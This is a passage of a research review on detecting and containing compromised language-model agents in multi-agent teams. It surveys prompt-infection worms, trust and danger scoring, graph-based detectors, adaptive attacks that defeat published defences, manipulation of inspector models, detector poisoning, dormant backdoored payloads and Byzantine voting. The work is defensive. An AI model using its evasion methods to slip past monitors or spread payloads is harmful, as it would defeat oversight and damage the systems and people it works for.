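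Most monitors of that period also did not check the details of each call, such as which file a program opened. They could not distinguish opening a harmless library from opening the password file, so an attacker might not need any padding.

The result has important limits, most of which Wagner and Soto list. They tested one attack on one program with one detector. They checked the disguised sequence against the normal record but never ran it against a protected machine. Forrest and colleagues add that the attacker must be able to inject code and needs precise knowledge of the normal record, which varies from site to site. Only 29 per cent of the patterns in the MIT record for lpr also appeared in the record from the University of New Mexico. Wagner and Soto had argued that an attacker could examine several similar machines and use only behaviour common to all of them, but did not test how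 well this works.

Differences between sites would probably protect the team of 20 less, because its agents share a model and framework that an attacker can copy. The agents' different roles would still produce somewhat different records, so an attack disguised as a testing agent's work, for example, might look odd coming from the release agent.

Wagner and Soto recommend keeping the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, and monitoring the details of each call and whether it fails. Both measures make it harder for an attacker to mimic normal behaviour, but they also cause more false alarms, because unusual but legitimate actions are more likely to fall outside the record.

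### Looking for damage

All these methods assume that foreign behaviour is dangerous and familiar behaviour is safe. In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger challenged the equivalent assumption in biology. The body tolerates food and gut bacteria even though they are foreign, so her danger theory proposed that the immune system responds mainly to signs of damage, such as the substances that injured cells release.

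In the team of 20, a detector that responds to foreignness may raise an alarm when a customer sends an unfamiliar but harmless request. It may also miss a mimicry attack, which causes harm through familiar actions. A detector that responds to damage could in principle handle both cases correctly, if the damage is visible.

In 2005 Julie Greensmith, Uwe Aickelin and Steve Cayzer turned the theory into the dendritic cell algorithm. Dendritic cells collect material in the body's tissues and present it to T cells, a type of white blood cell, along with information about the conditions where they found it. In the algorithm, each artificial cell collects a sample of events and three kinds of signal: signs of known attacks, signs of damage or stress, and signs of normal operation. Once it has enough signals, the cell labels its whole sample dangerous or safe. An event's danger score is the proportion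 of samples containing it that were labelled dangerous. Many cells sample the same event at different times, so one brief coincidence between a harmless event and a stress signal has little effect on the score.

### A dendritic cell defence for language-model agents

Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, apply a simplified version to language-model agents. Each agent keeps three running totals for every other agent it deals with. C_P counts signs of known attacks such as prompt injection, C_D counts signs of trouble such as nonsensical output or abnormal use of a tool, and C_S counts signs of normal operation. When the totals together pass a threshold, the agent calculates a danger score:

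k = (w_D C_D + w_P C_P − w_S C_S) / (w_D C_D + w_P C_P + w_S C_S)

The weights w set how much each kind of signal counts. The score runs from −1 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). For example, if all the weights are 1 and an agent has collected 5 units of trouble, 3 of known attack and 2 of normal operation, the score is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. The totals return to zero after the score is calculated.

The agent rates its trust in the other agent between 0 and 1 and uses the danger score to adjust that rating. When it plans an action, it applies a penalty that grows with the danger score and shrinks with trust. Agents also regularly exchange trust ratings with randomly chosen peers and average them, a process called gossip. A shared model, which the agents train together using encrypted updates, converts raw messages and measurements into the three kinds of signal.

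The researchers tested the system with ten language models, on programming, mathematics, translation, text comparison and a cooperative cooking game. In one test, they altered messages with a probability of 20 per cent by swapping words or adding negations. The table shows how much these faults reduced performance with GPT-4o, and how much of the loss each system recovered.

| System | Loss of performance | Share of loss recovered |
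|---|---|---|
| Darabi and colleagues | 4.8% | 93.4% |
| H-MAS | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| AutoAgents | 29.1% | 12.5% |
| MAPPO | 62.1% | 0% |
| MADDPG | 65.0% | 0% |

The four baselines are methods for organising or training groups of agents, and none is a security system, so the comparison does not show how well the system would perform compared with another defence. Darabi and colleagues point out that MAPPO and MADDPG assume the other agents are reliable, so it is unsurprising that these two methods handled faults badly.

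In a separate test, the researchers replaced one agent with a malicious one that tried to mislead the group. Without any record of trust, the system identified the malicious agent in 18 per cent of runs, and that agent steered the group's decision in 65.4 per cent. When agents used only their own experience of each other, the figures were 73 and 15.2 per cent. When they also used gossip, the figures were 94 and 1.5 per cent. Trust and gossip helped in this test, but the researchers did not run a version without the danger signals, so the results do not show whether looking for damage works better than looking for unfamiliar behaviour.

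The malicious agent also followed a fixed role and did not adapt to the detector. An attacker who understood the danger score could mix harmful messages with helpful ones, much as a mimicry attack mixes harmful system calls with harmless ones. If a harmful message produces 4 units of trouble and the surrounding messages produce 6 units of normal operation, the score is −0.2, which counts as safe. Darabi and colleagues leave attacks by several cooperating agents to future work and do not report how often the system wrongly flagged a sound agent.

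The trust record is also weak against infected agents, which may have behaved well for months before they were infected. Suppose an agent starts with a trust of 0.5 and receives 100 scores of −0.6, which raise its trust to 0.94 when the scaling factor in the researchers' update rule is 5. If a payload then infects the agent and it receives ten scores of 0.6, its trust falls only to 0.86, whereas a newcomer's would fall from 0.5 to 0.12. It would take 100 such scores to bring the infected agent back to 0.5. Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that evidence accumulates indefinitely, and propose letting old evidence fade.

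Some infections may also cause little visible damage. The shared model learns partly from results, treating an interaction as abnormal if poor performance or a sharp drop in trust follows it. An agent that copies a password to an outside server while finishing its work on time might meet neither condition. The asymptomatic carriers in the *AgentWorm* trials present a similar problem, because they passed on the payload without carrying out its harmful action.

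### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that catches nearly every attack can be hard to use if attacks are rare, because most of its alarms may be false. Suppose a company's agents exchange 1,000,000 messages a day, of which ten are malicious, and a detector catches 99 per cent of malicious messages but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which about ten are real.

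In general, if p is the share of messages that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, this share depends mostly on how f compares with p. People tend to overlook p and assume that a 99 per cent accurate detector is right about 99 per cent of its alarms, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In the table, the detection rate stays at 99 per cent and only the false-alarm rate changes.

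| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent instead would add only one real alarm every ten days. Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance, contrary to what researchers had thought. Shen and colleagues suggest tolerating an autoimmunity rate of 1 to 5 per cent in their immune-style design, which by this standard would be far too high for a system that acts on every message.

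These false alarms do damage if the response is automatic. Suppose the company has 1,000 agents that each send 1,000 messages a day, and an alarm cuts off the sender for an hour. An agent sends 100 messages on average between false alarms, which takes about 2.4 hours, and then loses an hour. The company would lose about 29 per cent of its agents' working time to stop ten malicious messages a day. Other agents would also have to wait for work from quarantined agents.

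An attacker could make matters worse without infecting any agent. If the attacker sends harmless text that resembles a prompt injection, and agents quote it to each other, the defence will cut off one uninfected agent after another, much as an autoimmune disease attacks healthy tissue.

### Staged responses

Ignoring the alarms would make the detector pointless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes policies based on waiting times instead of acting on every signal. Another compromise is the pH monitor, which delays a program briefly after an isolated unusual system call and for longer after a cluster of them. Forrest and colleagues argue that such graduated responses let a system tolerate imperfect detection.

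The company could do something similar by holding each suspicious message for 30 seconds instead of cutting off its sender. With ten false alarms a day, each agent's messages would be held for a total of five minutes. The delay gives a slower or more compute-intensive detector time to examine the message, but it does not stop a payload by itself.

If that second detector had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms would remain, along with nearly all the real ones. A third such check would leave about one false alarm a day. About 90 per cent of alarms would then be real, and the company could reasonably cut off the sender automatically.

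The checks are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Two language models may both flag any message that contains a password command, even when an administrator has legitimately asked for one. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 remain. Checks work better together when they use different evidence, such as the wording of the message and the permissions it would require.

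The defender can also wait for several alarms about the same agent before acting. Suppose the company cuts off an agent only if the detector flags at least five of its messages in a block of 20. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of 1 per cent, the company would wrongly cut off a sound agent about once a fortnight. An infected agent that sent five malicious messages in one block would be cut off about 95 per cent of the time.

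This rule works well against a payload that spreads in bursts, but an attacker could send one malicious message a day from each infected agent and never reach the threshold. The rule could also cut off hundreds of sound agents at once after a software update, because every agent may start to behave in ways that are missing from the record of normal behaviour and set off repeated false alarms. The company can reduce this risk by updating a few agents first and recording their new behaviour before updating the rest. It must be sure that the update is clean, because any malicious behaviour it records then will count as normal afterwards.

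## Detecting infected agents from their messages and actions

An infected agent can save a poisoned note, message another agent and use its normal tools without making an unusual system call. To find it, a defender has to look at what the agents write to each other and what they do afterwards.

### Labelling messages from other agents

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied a self-replicating instruction that travels along a chain of agents. The first agent reads an email, PDF or web page that contains the instruction, and the others work on its output as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, attacks succeeded about 20 per cent less often, because a single agent that did not obey could stop the instruction from spreading.

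Their defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sender's name in front of every agent's message so the recipient can tell it from a user's request. Used alone, it lowered attack success by only 5 per cent. This did not surprise Lee and Tiwari, since ordinary prompt injections also work on models that know they are reading an email.

The tag worked much better in combination with other safeguards. When agents also had an instruction never to modify the user's request, 3 per cent of attacks succeeded. The sandwich defence, which repeats the user's request around other agents' messages, stopped almost no attacks alone but cut attack success to 16 per cent with the tag. Marking, which inserts a special symbol to separate agents' text from the user's, let 76 per cent of attacks through alone and none with the tag. A likely explanation is that naming the sender gives an agent no reason to ignore a message,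 because other agents normally pass on legitimate work. A rule about protecting the user's request gives it that reason, but the agent can follow the rule only if it knows which text came from the user.

Marking originally stopped every attack. The 76 per cent figure comes from a counterattack that Lee and Tiwari designed after seeing how the defence worked. They wrote all their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones may also get past tagging.

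### Judging an agent by its contacts

A tag identifies the sender but does not show whether the sender is infected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, try to work this out from the whole conversation. After each round, their system does the following:

1. It draws a graph in which the agents are points and their messages are the connections. A language tool turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
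2. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that sent it messages. The result reflects the agent's contacts as well as its own words.
3. The network estimates the probability that each agent is under attack.
4. The system cuts the outgoing connections of the agents it flags, so nobody receives their messages in the next round.

In the team of 20, a message that recommends skipping a security check might look like one agent's poor judgement. It becomes more suspicious if three agents that received it start recommending the same thing.

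The network learns from simulated conversations in which the researchers know which agents are attackers. It can then monitor groups of other sizes without retraining. Wang and colleagues report that it lowered the success rate of prompt injection by 21 to 22 percentage points on two sets of questions, that of attacks through tools by about 13 points, and that of memory poisoning by about 16.

These gains came mostly from stopping attacks from spreading between agents. In one test, agents running on GPT-4o-mini passed messages along a chain while answering common-sense questions. Without a defence, the attack success rate rose from 29 per cent at the start to 46 per cent after three rounds. With G-Safeguard, it was 27.5 per cent after the same number of rounds.

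### Separating attackers from their victims

Cutting off an attacking agent does not help the agents it has already infected. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) let attacking agents act for one round, then compared a response that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with the infected agents. After three rounds, attack success under the attacker-only response was 11 per cent higher for poisoned memories and 30 per cent higher for tool attacks.

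INFA-GUARD estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and, separately, the probability that it is infected. It uses the same kind of graph as G-Safeguard but adds a history. For each agent, the detector receives the latest message, the change since the previous round and the average of all rounds so far. An agent that becomes infected and adopts the attacker's position should show a sudden change, while an attacker may have been consistent from the start.

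The network learns from labelled examples of both kinds of agent. Training also adds a penalty for implausible guesses:

P × (1 − A)² × (1 − I)²

P is the estimated probability that an agent is infected. A and I are the highest attack and infection probabilities among its neighbours. Since an infection must come from a neighbour, the penalty is large when an agent looks infected but its neighbours all look sound. If P is 0.8 and both A and I are 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour is probably an attacker and A rises to 0.9, the penalty drops below 0.01.

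INFA-GUARD applies similar reasoning at runtime when an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours has raised an alarm. If the agent is more than two steps from any known attacker and its infection probability is not rising, the system treats the detection as a false alarm. Otherwise it flags the agent's most suspicious neighbour, which can expose an attacker whose own messages look normal.

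INFA-GUARD replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's instructions, memory and tools. It keeps infected agents in place but uses GPT-4o to rewrite their replies without the malicious content. Zhou and colleagues expect infected agents to recover as sound messages become dominant again.

The table shows the results after three rounds with no defence, with G-Safeguard and with INFA-GUARD. Attack success is the share of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly. Task performance is the share of questions that most agents answered correctly or, for tool attacks, the share of cases in which most agents resisted.

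| Model and attack | Attack success: none / G-Safeguard / INFA-GUARD | Task performance: none / G-Safeguard / INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, injection, common-sense questions | 59.3 / 31.7 / 23.3% | 41.7 / 68.3 / 76.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, injection, academic questions | 41.0 / 17.5 / 15.0% | 60.0 / 81.7 / 85.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, injection, arithmetic | 18.0 / 6.7 / 6.7% | 81.7 / 93.3 / 93.3% |
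| GPT-4o-mini, tools | 67.5 / 13.1 / 2.1% | 33.3 / 88.7 / 98.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, memory | 38.3 / 18.0 / 6.1% | 63.3 / 83.3 / 96.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, injection, common-sense questions | 79.3 / 26.3 / 13.4% | 16.7 / 78.3 / 86.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, injection, academic questions | 58.3 / 22.7 / 20.0% | 38.3 / 78.3 / 81.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, injection, arithmetic | 11.0 / 3.3 / 3.3% | 90.0 / 96.7 / 96.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, tools | 14.3 / 7.3 / 3.7% | 86.7 / 93.3 / 98.3% |
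| Qwen3-235B, memory | 44.0 / 13.3 / 8.7% | 53.3 / 88.3 / 91.7% |

INFA-GUARD matched or beat G-Safeguard in every comparison, but AgentSafe did better than INFA-GUARD on tool attacks against Qwen3, cutting attack success to 0.3 per cent. AgentSafe restricts agents' access to information and checks their identities.

The comparison also favours INFA-GUARD because its instructions to GPT-4o include giving the correct answer, help that G-Safeguard did not have. Some of the improvement for the GPT-4o-mini agents may therefore come from a stronger model answering the question for them. When Zhou and colleagues removed the replacing and rewriting step, attack success rose to 12.9 per cent, a larger increase than from removing any other part of the system.

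INFA-GUARD also worked in larger groups without retraining. After three rounds, it reduced attack success from 20.9 to 9.1 per cent among 20 agents and from 17.3 to 9.2 per cent among 50. It increased the number of tokens the agents' models processed by only 7 to 9 per cent.

A team with specialised roles would be harder to repair than the teams in these tests, where every agent answered the same question and a copy of one could easily replace another. If INFA-GUARD replaced the release agent in the team of 20 with a copy of a testing agent, no agent could publish. Neither measure in the table counts how often INFA-GUARD replaced an uninfected agent by mistake.

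### Remembering how earlier attacks worked

INFA-GUARD's detector does not change after training, whereas *AgentAntibody* describes a system that learns from each attack. This system is designed to catch harmful actions that fit the user's request. For example, a user asks an agent to handle requests for a financial report, and an outsider emails to ask for a copy. Sending the report is part of the task, but the user wants to approve anything that leaves the company and has not told the agent.

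The system stores what it learns as "antibodies". Each contains a short description of an attack pattern and an "epitope" with three fields: the action the text is meant to trigger, how the request is framed, and how this affects the user's task. It also lists conditions that indicate an attack, exceptions that rule one out, a threshold and a response. The antibody leaves out names and addresses so it can match the same trick from a different sender.

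When new text arrives, the system first picks out antibodies with similar descriptions. A language model then scores how well the text fits each of the three fields, from 0 to 1, and the system calculates its confidence in the match:

C = G × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3

The three s values are the scores. G is 0 if any exception applies, and otherwise the share of the listed conditions that the text meets. In the financial report example, the scores are 1, 0.75 and 1, and both conditions hold, so G is 1 and C is 0.92, above the antibody's threshold of 0.75. The system stops the agent from sending the report to that address and asks the user for approval, while the agent continues with the rest of the task. If the user had already approved the disclosure, G would be 0 and there would be no match.

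What happens next depends on the outcome:

- If the user reports a successful attack that matched nothing, the system creates a new antibody.
- If an antibody matched but the attack still succeeded, the system first strengthens the response.
- If the user reports a false alarm, the system adds an exception, narrows the epitope or raises the threshold.
- If the system blocked something and the user said nothing, it records the event but cannot change the response or the threshold.

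The researchers tested the system on AgentDojo, on the newer benchmark AgentDyn, whose tasks require agents to follow some outside instructions, and on their own LatentBoundaryBench, which contains cases like the financial report. The table averages the results for four models and compares MELON, an earlier defence, with the system when it starts with no antibodies. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, MELON treats them as caused by the outside material.

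| Benchmark | Attack success: none / MELON / AgentAntibody | User's task completed under attack: none / MELON / AgentAntibody |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 37.3 / 2.0 / 4.2% | 61.3 / 44.9 / 67.5% |
| AgentDyn | 36.9 / 0.2 / 8.8% | 55.8 / 27.6 / 55.6% |
| LatentBoundaryBench | 89.2 / 4.0 / 3.0% | 90.9 / 4.5 / 94.8% |

MELON usually stopped more attacks but blocked much legitimate work. AgentAntibody preserved that work because its responses were narrow. With a version of AgentAntibody that abandoned the whole task after every match, GPT-4o-mini completed only 13.8 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, down from 57.5 per cent.

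The cumulative success rate of attacks fell from 35 per cent after the first five to 6.1 per cent after 80, which means that about two of the first five succeeded but only about three of the next 75. On LatentBoundaryBench, every attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded when the system stored the exact text of past attacks instead of epitopes.

After 80 attacks, the library held an average of only 2.4 antibodies. The researchers take this as evidence that antibodies transfer well to new cases, but it may also mean that the benchmark attacks were variations on a few patterns. A worm's payload could also spread to other agents before a user reported the first infection.

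### A six-layer immune system

Shen and colleagues propose a six-layer Agent-Native Immune System. In the top layer, agents would share defences so that one agent's experience protects the rest. The table lists each layer with the closest method described so far that researchers have tested separately.

| Layer | Function | Closest tested method |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Hardware | Proves an agent's identity and that its software is unaltered | – |
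| 1. Barrier | Isolates risky operations before the model reasons about them | Kairos's virtual machine and monitor |
| 2. Innate | Applies fixed rules, attack signatures and records of normal behaviour | System-call monitoring |
| 3. Adaptive | Creates new defences against new attacks | AgentAntibody |
| 4. Ecological | Checks messages and trust between agents | G-Safeguard and INFA-GUARD |
| 5. Collective | Distributes defences to other agents | Shared trust ratings, as in Darabi and colleagues' system |

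The complete six-layer design is still a proposal, and tests of these methods do not show that the layers would work together. Shen and colleagues also expect that defences that adjust a model's internal state will resist malicious prompts better than written rules do, but they offer no experiment to support this.

In Shen and colleagues' plan for sharing "vaccines", the system would test each vaccine on a collection of harmless behaviour before releasing it, and each would carry an expiry date and a digital signature. The signature proves which agent sent the vaccine, but not that the agent had not been compromised. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that agents could spread malicious vaccines.

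### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In most of the results above, the researchers fixed the attacks before testing the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. Attack success exceeded 90 per cent against most of the defences, although the majority had rates near zero in their original evaluations. The attacks came from automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded in every case.

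The 12 included MELON, PIGuard (a small classifier that flags suspicious text) and Meta SecAlign (a model trained to ignore injected instructions). *AgentAntibody* tested MELON and PIGuard with fixed attacks. None of the 12 was a graph-based detector or an immune-style system.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and the sandwich defence | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
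| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | 0–2% | 71% |
| MELON | 0–5% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The fixed-attack figures for PIGuard and MELON are from *AgentAntibody*'s AgentDojo tests, which used different models, so the size of the difference is only approximate. The table also casts doubt on LLM Tagging, because two of the safeguards that made tagging effective are weak against attackers who adapt. One of them is marking, which Lee and Tiwari took from Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues did not test either safeguard with tags, though.

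The attackers had two advantages that a real attacker might lack: plenty of computing power, and an automated search that received each detector's verdict and confidence score. Someone attacking the team of 20 might never see those scores, but if the team used a public detector, the attacker could practice against a private copy.

The attacks still succeeded when Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors. Independent checks can remove most false alarms, but an attacker can keep revising one message until it passes them all.

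Limits on actions may be more durable. In *AutoDojo*, rewritten attacks gained only about two percentage points against Progent, which restricts tool calls, although that study used different attacks and models.

### Persuading the inspector

When a language model inspects messages, the suspicious text can include instructions for the inspector as well as for the agents.

Lee and Tiwari measured this effect in a simulated town where agents talk in random pairs. A language model rates the importance of each memory from 1 to 10, and agents are more likely to recall important ones. GPT-4o gave the payload an average rating of 1.94, but when they added a sentence asking for a high rating, it gave the payload 10 every time. The infection then reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns, whereas without the added sentence it died out after three turns because the agents stopped recalling the payload.

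INFA-GUARD's rewriting model and AgentAntibody's matching model are exposed to this kind of manipulation because both read text from attackers. A classifier such as PIGuard does not follow instructions, but an attacker can evade it with wording that resembles benign text. Many of the successful messages in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like ordinary office procedures. A detector strict enough to catch them would also stop many harmless messages, which matters because attacks are rare.

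Defenders can give the inspector facts that the attacker cannot rewrite. In LatentBoundaryBench, ordinary software checks whether a recipient belongs to the company or whether the user has paid someone before. An attacker who claims to be a colleague in a message still cannot use that message to add themselves to the staff directory. These checks protect only decisions that depend on recorded facts.

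### Teaching the detector false lessons

An attacker can also manipulate what a detector learns. Suppose an attacker acting as an outside reviewer repeatedly asks for harmless documents. AgentAntibody interrupts each request, and the user marks each interruption as a false alarm. AgentAntibody might then add an exception for outside reviewers, which the attacker could use to request a confidential report. An attacker can also do the opposite, tricking the user into reporting normal work as malicious so that the system starts blocking it.

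The system has safeguards against poisoned memory. Before saving a change, it removes names and other specific details, checks that a new attack pattern still works when the wording changes, and replays the event. Only the user's explicit reports can loosen or tighten a threshold, so an attacker cannot move one just by triggering many blocks.

These checks confirm that a change fits the user's report, but not that the report was right. Removing names can make a mistake worse, because an exception based on one trusted reviewer may then apply to anyone who makes a similar request. If agents share their libraries, as Shen and colleagues propose, one false lesson could weaken them all. It would be safer to limit each new exception to the user who created it until someone else has reviewed it.

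### Payloads that have not acted

INFA-GUARD identifies an infected agent by a change in its answers, so an agent that stores a payload but keeps answering correctly does not count as infected. The asymptomatic carriers in *AgentWorm* similarly did no visible harm. If the payload is triggered by a date or a customer's name, a detector may find nothing in the agent's messages until the trigger appears.

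AgentAntibody has a better chance of catching a dormant payload, because it examines outside text before the agent acts on it. But it must recognise the text as malicious when it arrives, and it has no text to examine if the attacker trained a backdoor into the model. Because the agent's behaviour gives no sign of a dormant payload, defenders would have to look for it in stored files and the model itself.

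Even an active payload can spread before it is detected, because INFA-GUARD needs to observe at least one round of conversation. In the team of 20, a poisoned note in the shared memory could infect several more agents before INFA-GUARD produces its first result. A monitor could prevent this by holding messages until it has checked them, but this would delay every message.

### How a weak detector can still help

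Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Detectors can also slow a worm. If each infected agent would otherwise infect 1.3 others, a detector that let 71 per cent of transmissions through would lower the reproduction number to 0.92, and the infection would tend to die out. A detector that let 95 per cent through would lower it only to 1.24, and the infection could keep spreading.

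To make this calculation, a designer needs the detector's result against adaptive attackers. If a detector let through 2 per cent of transmissions in a test with fixed attacks, the calculation would give a reproduction number of 0.03, and the designer might wrongly conclude that the agents could safely share everything. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence and making it easy for outsiders to try to break it.

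## Outvoting a compromised component

A system can tolerate an infected agent without identifying it if several components do the same job and the majority decides. For example, five agents in the team of 20 might review each code change before release. If each approves a malicious change 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least three will approve it only about 0.9 per cent of the time.

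Outvoting a compromised reviewer only works if all the reviewers consider the same change, the votes are counted correctly, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. An attacker can interfere with any of these conditions.

### Why three components cannot outvote one liar

A component with a Byzantine fault may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different false information to different peers. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which generals must agree on a plan although some are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent.

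Suppose the planning agent tells two release agents, A and B, either to publish or to hold, and A and B then compare what they heard. A heard "publish", but B reports "hold". There are two possible explanations:

- B is infected and is lying. The planning agent is sound, so A must publish.
- The planning agent is infected and gave A and B different orders. A has received exactly the same messages as before, so it publishes again. By the same reasoning B obeys the order it heard and holds, so two sound agents do different things.

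Further messages do not help if the infected agent keeps repeating the same false claims. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one and refer them to a rigorous proof.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" shows that tolerating f faulty components takes at least 3f + 1 in total. The proof relies on the fact that three generals cannot be sure of reaching agreement if one is a traitor. If some method worked with only 3f components, each of the three generals could simulate f of them. A single traitor would then control f simulated components, which the method could tolerate, so the generals could agree despite the traitor, contradicting the three-general result.

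Four components are enough to tolerate one fault. The planning agent sends its order to three release agents, each of which forwards the order it received to the other two and then follows the majority of its three values. If one release agent is compromised, the other two still have two correct values each. If the planning agent is compromised, the release agents all work correctly, so they share the same three values and make the same choice, using a default if there is no majority.

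The team of 20 could tolerate six faulty agents, since 3 × 6 + 1 is 19. In the earlier example of the poisoned web page, the coding agent and about six others became infected, which is too many. The original method would also be unusable at this size. It adds another nested round of exchanges for each fault it has to tolerate, so 20 agents would need about 275 million messages to tolerate six faults.

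Digital signatures make it harder for a compromised component to send false messages. If the planning agent signs its orders, B cannot forge a "hold", and if the planning agent signs two different orders, the conflicting signatures reveal it. Three components can then agree on an order even if one is compromised. A majority vote still needs more sound voters than faulty ones, so tolerating f faulty voters takes at least 2f + 1 voters in total. The summary of Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) gives the same number for systems with signatures. But malicious code in an infected agent can make it validly sign anything.

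### How practical agreement works

In 1999 Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, which describes a method fast enough for ordinary servers. The method runs 3f + 1 copies of a service to tolerate up to f faulty copies. One copy, the primary, proposes the order of requests.

1. **Request.** A client asks the primary for an operation.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a number and sends it to the other copies.
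3. **Prepare.** Each copy that accepts the proposal tells all the others. A copy that has the proposal and 2f matching messages knows that, under this primary, no other request can get the same number.
4. **Commit.** The copies tell each other that they have reached this point. After 2f + 1 matching messages, a copy carries out the request, and its place in the order is safe even if the primary is later replaced.
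5. **Reply.** Each copy sends its result straight to the client, which accepts a result once f + 1 copies have returned it. At least one of those copies must be sound.

If the primary stalls, the others time out and move to a new one. The method relies on overlap between groups of copies. Among four copies, any two groups of three share at least two members. At most one of those is faulty, so at least one is sound and will not support two different requests for the same number. The method needs 3f + 1 copies even though it authenticates messages, because on a real network a copy cannot tell whether another has stopped responding or is just slow.

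Sound copies carry out the same requests in the same order, but those requests may still be harmful. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and agreement ensures only that every processor uses the same ones. If a poisoned note in the shared memory recommends a malicious package, four copies of the planning agent can agree on its text and then all follow it. For important values, Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate input devices, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system.

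### Comparing answers that differ in wording

Castro and Liskov's method assumes that non-faulty copies return identical results. Non-faulty language models may describe the same bug in different words or reach different conclusions from one run to the next, so the system needs a way to decide which answers match.

Discussion is an unreliable way for agents to reach agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the starting numbers. The agents had no stake in which number won. Without any attacker, 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded, and the success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. With the larger of the two models tested, merely warning the agents that some might be malicious lowered the success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

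When Berdoz and colleagues added malicious agents to the group, those agents mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to a wrong value. Preventing agreement may be enough for an attacker if the team cannot release a security fix without a vote. The tests used two small models from one family, and stronger models may do better. Ordinary software can run an agreement protocol without these failures, so the agents need only supply the votes.

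Votes are easy to count when each agent chooses from a fixed list, such as "approve" or "reject". For open-ended answers, some systems give more weight to confident agents. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, measured confidence either by asking the agents or by estimating it from a model's internal activity. They report correct group answers with six of seven agents faulty, and describe their results as exceeding the classical one-third limit on faulty agents.

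The limit, however, assumes that faulty components lie in the most damaging way possible. The faulty agents in these tests were weaker models that gave wrong answers by mistake, and Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task that strong models tended to answer correctly and weak ones did not. Under those conditions, a confidence score can find one strong agent among six weak ones.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this method on groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker that always falsely claimed to be completely certain. When every agent was connected to every other, average accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 69.0 per cent before the exchange to 14.3 per cent after it.

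In their own method, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the senders' claims. It discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it must tolerate, then revises its answer using the rest. In the same test, accuracy stayed at 69.5 per cent. With n agents and T rounds, the method takes n(1 + 2T) model calls. Seven agents therefore need 49 calls for three rounds, compared with seven for a simple vote.

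An attacker can still try to manipulate the scoring model into giving a high score, as Lee and Tiwari did with memory ratings. A fixed list of votes prevents this kind of manipulation.

Other systems weight votes by past performance. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes one that uses reputation-weighted votes instead of equal ones, and *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) reports that its system tolerates a majority of adversarial agents. Like Darabi and colleagues' trust ratings, these scores are slow to reflect a new infection.

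### How much one bad agent costs different teams

The best-known comparison of team structures is *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers made one agent introduce subtle errors, either by rewriting its instructions or by altering its messages. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in linear teams, where each agent passes work to the next, by 10.5 per cent in flat teams, where all agents talk to each other, and by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, where one agent judges the work of others. It fell most in code generation (22.6 per cent) and least in translation (4.7 per cent).

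Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the top agent, which receives several versions of each answer. But the faulty agent was always a subordinate, such as a debater, so the results do not show what happens when the top agent, such as the judge, is infected.

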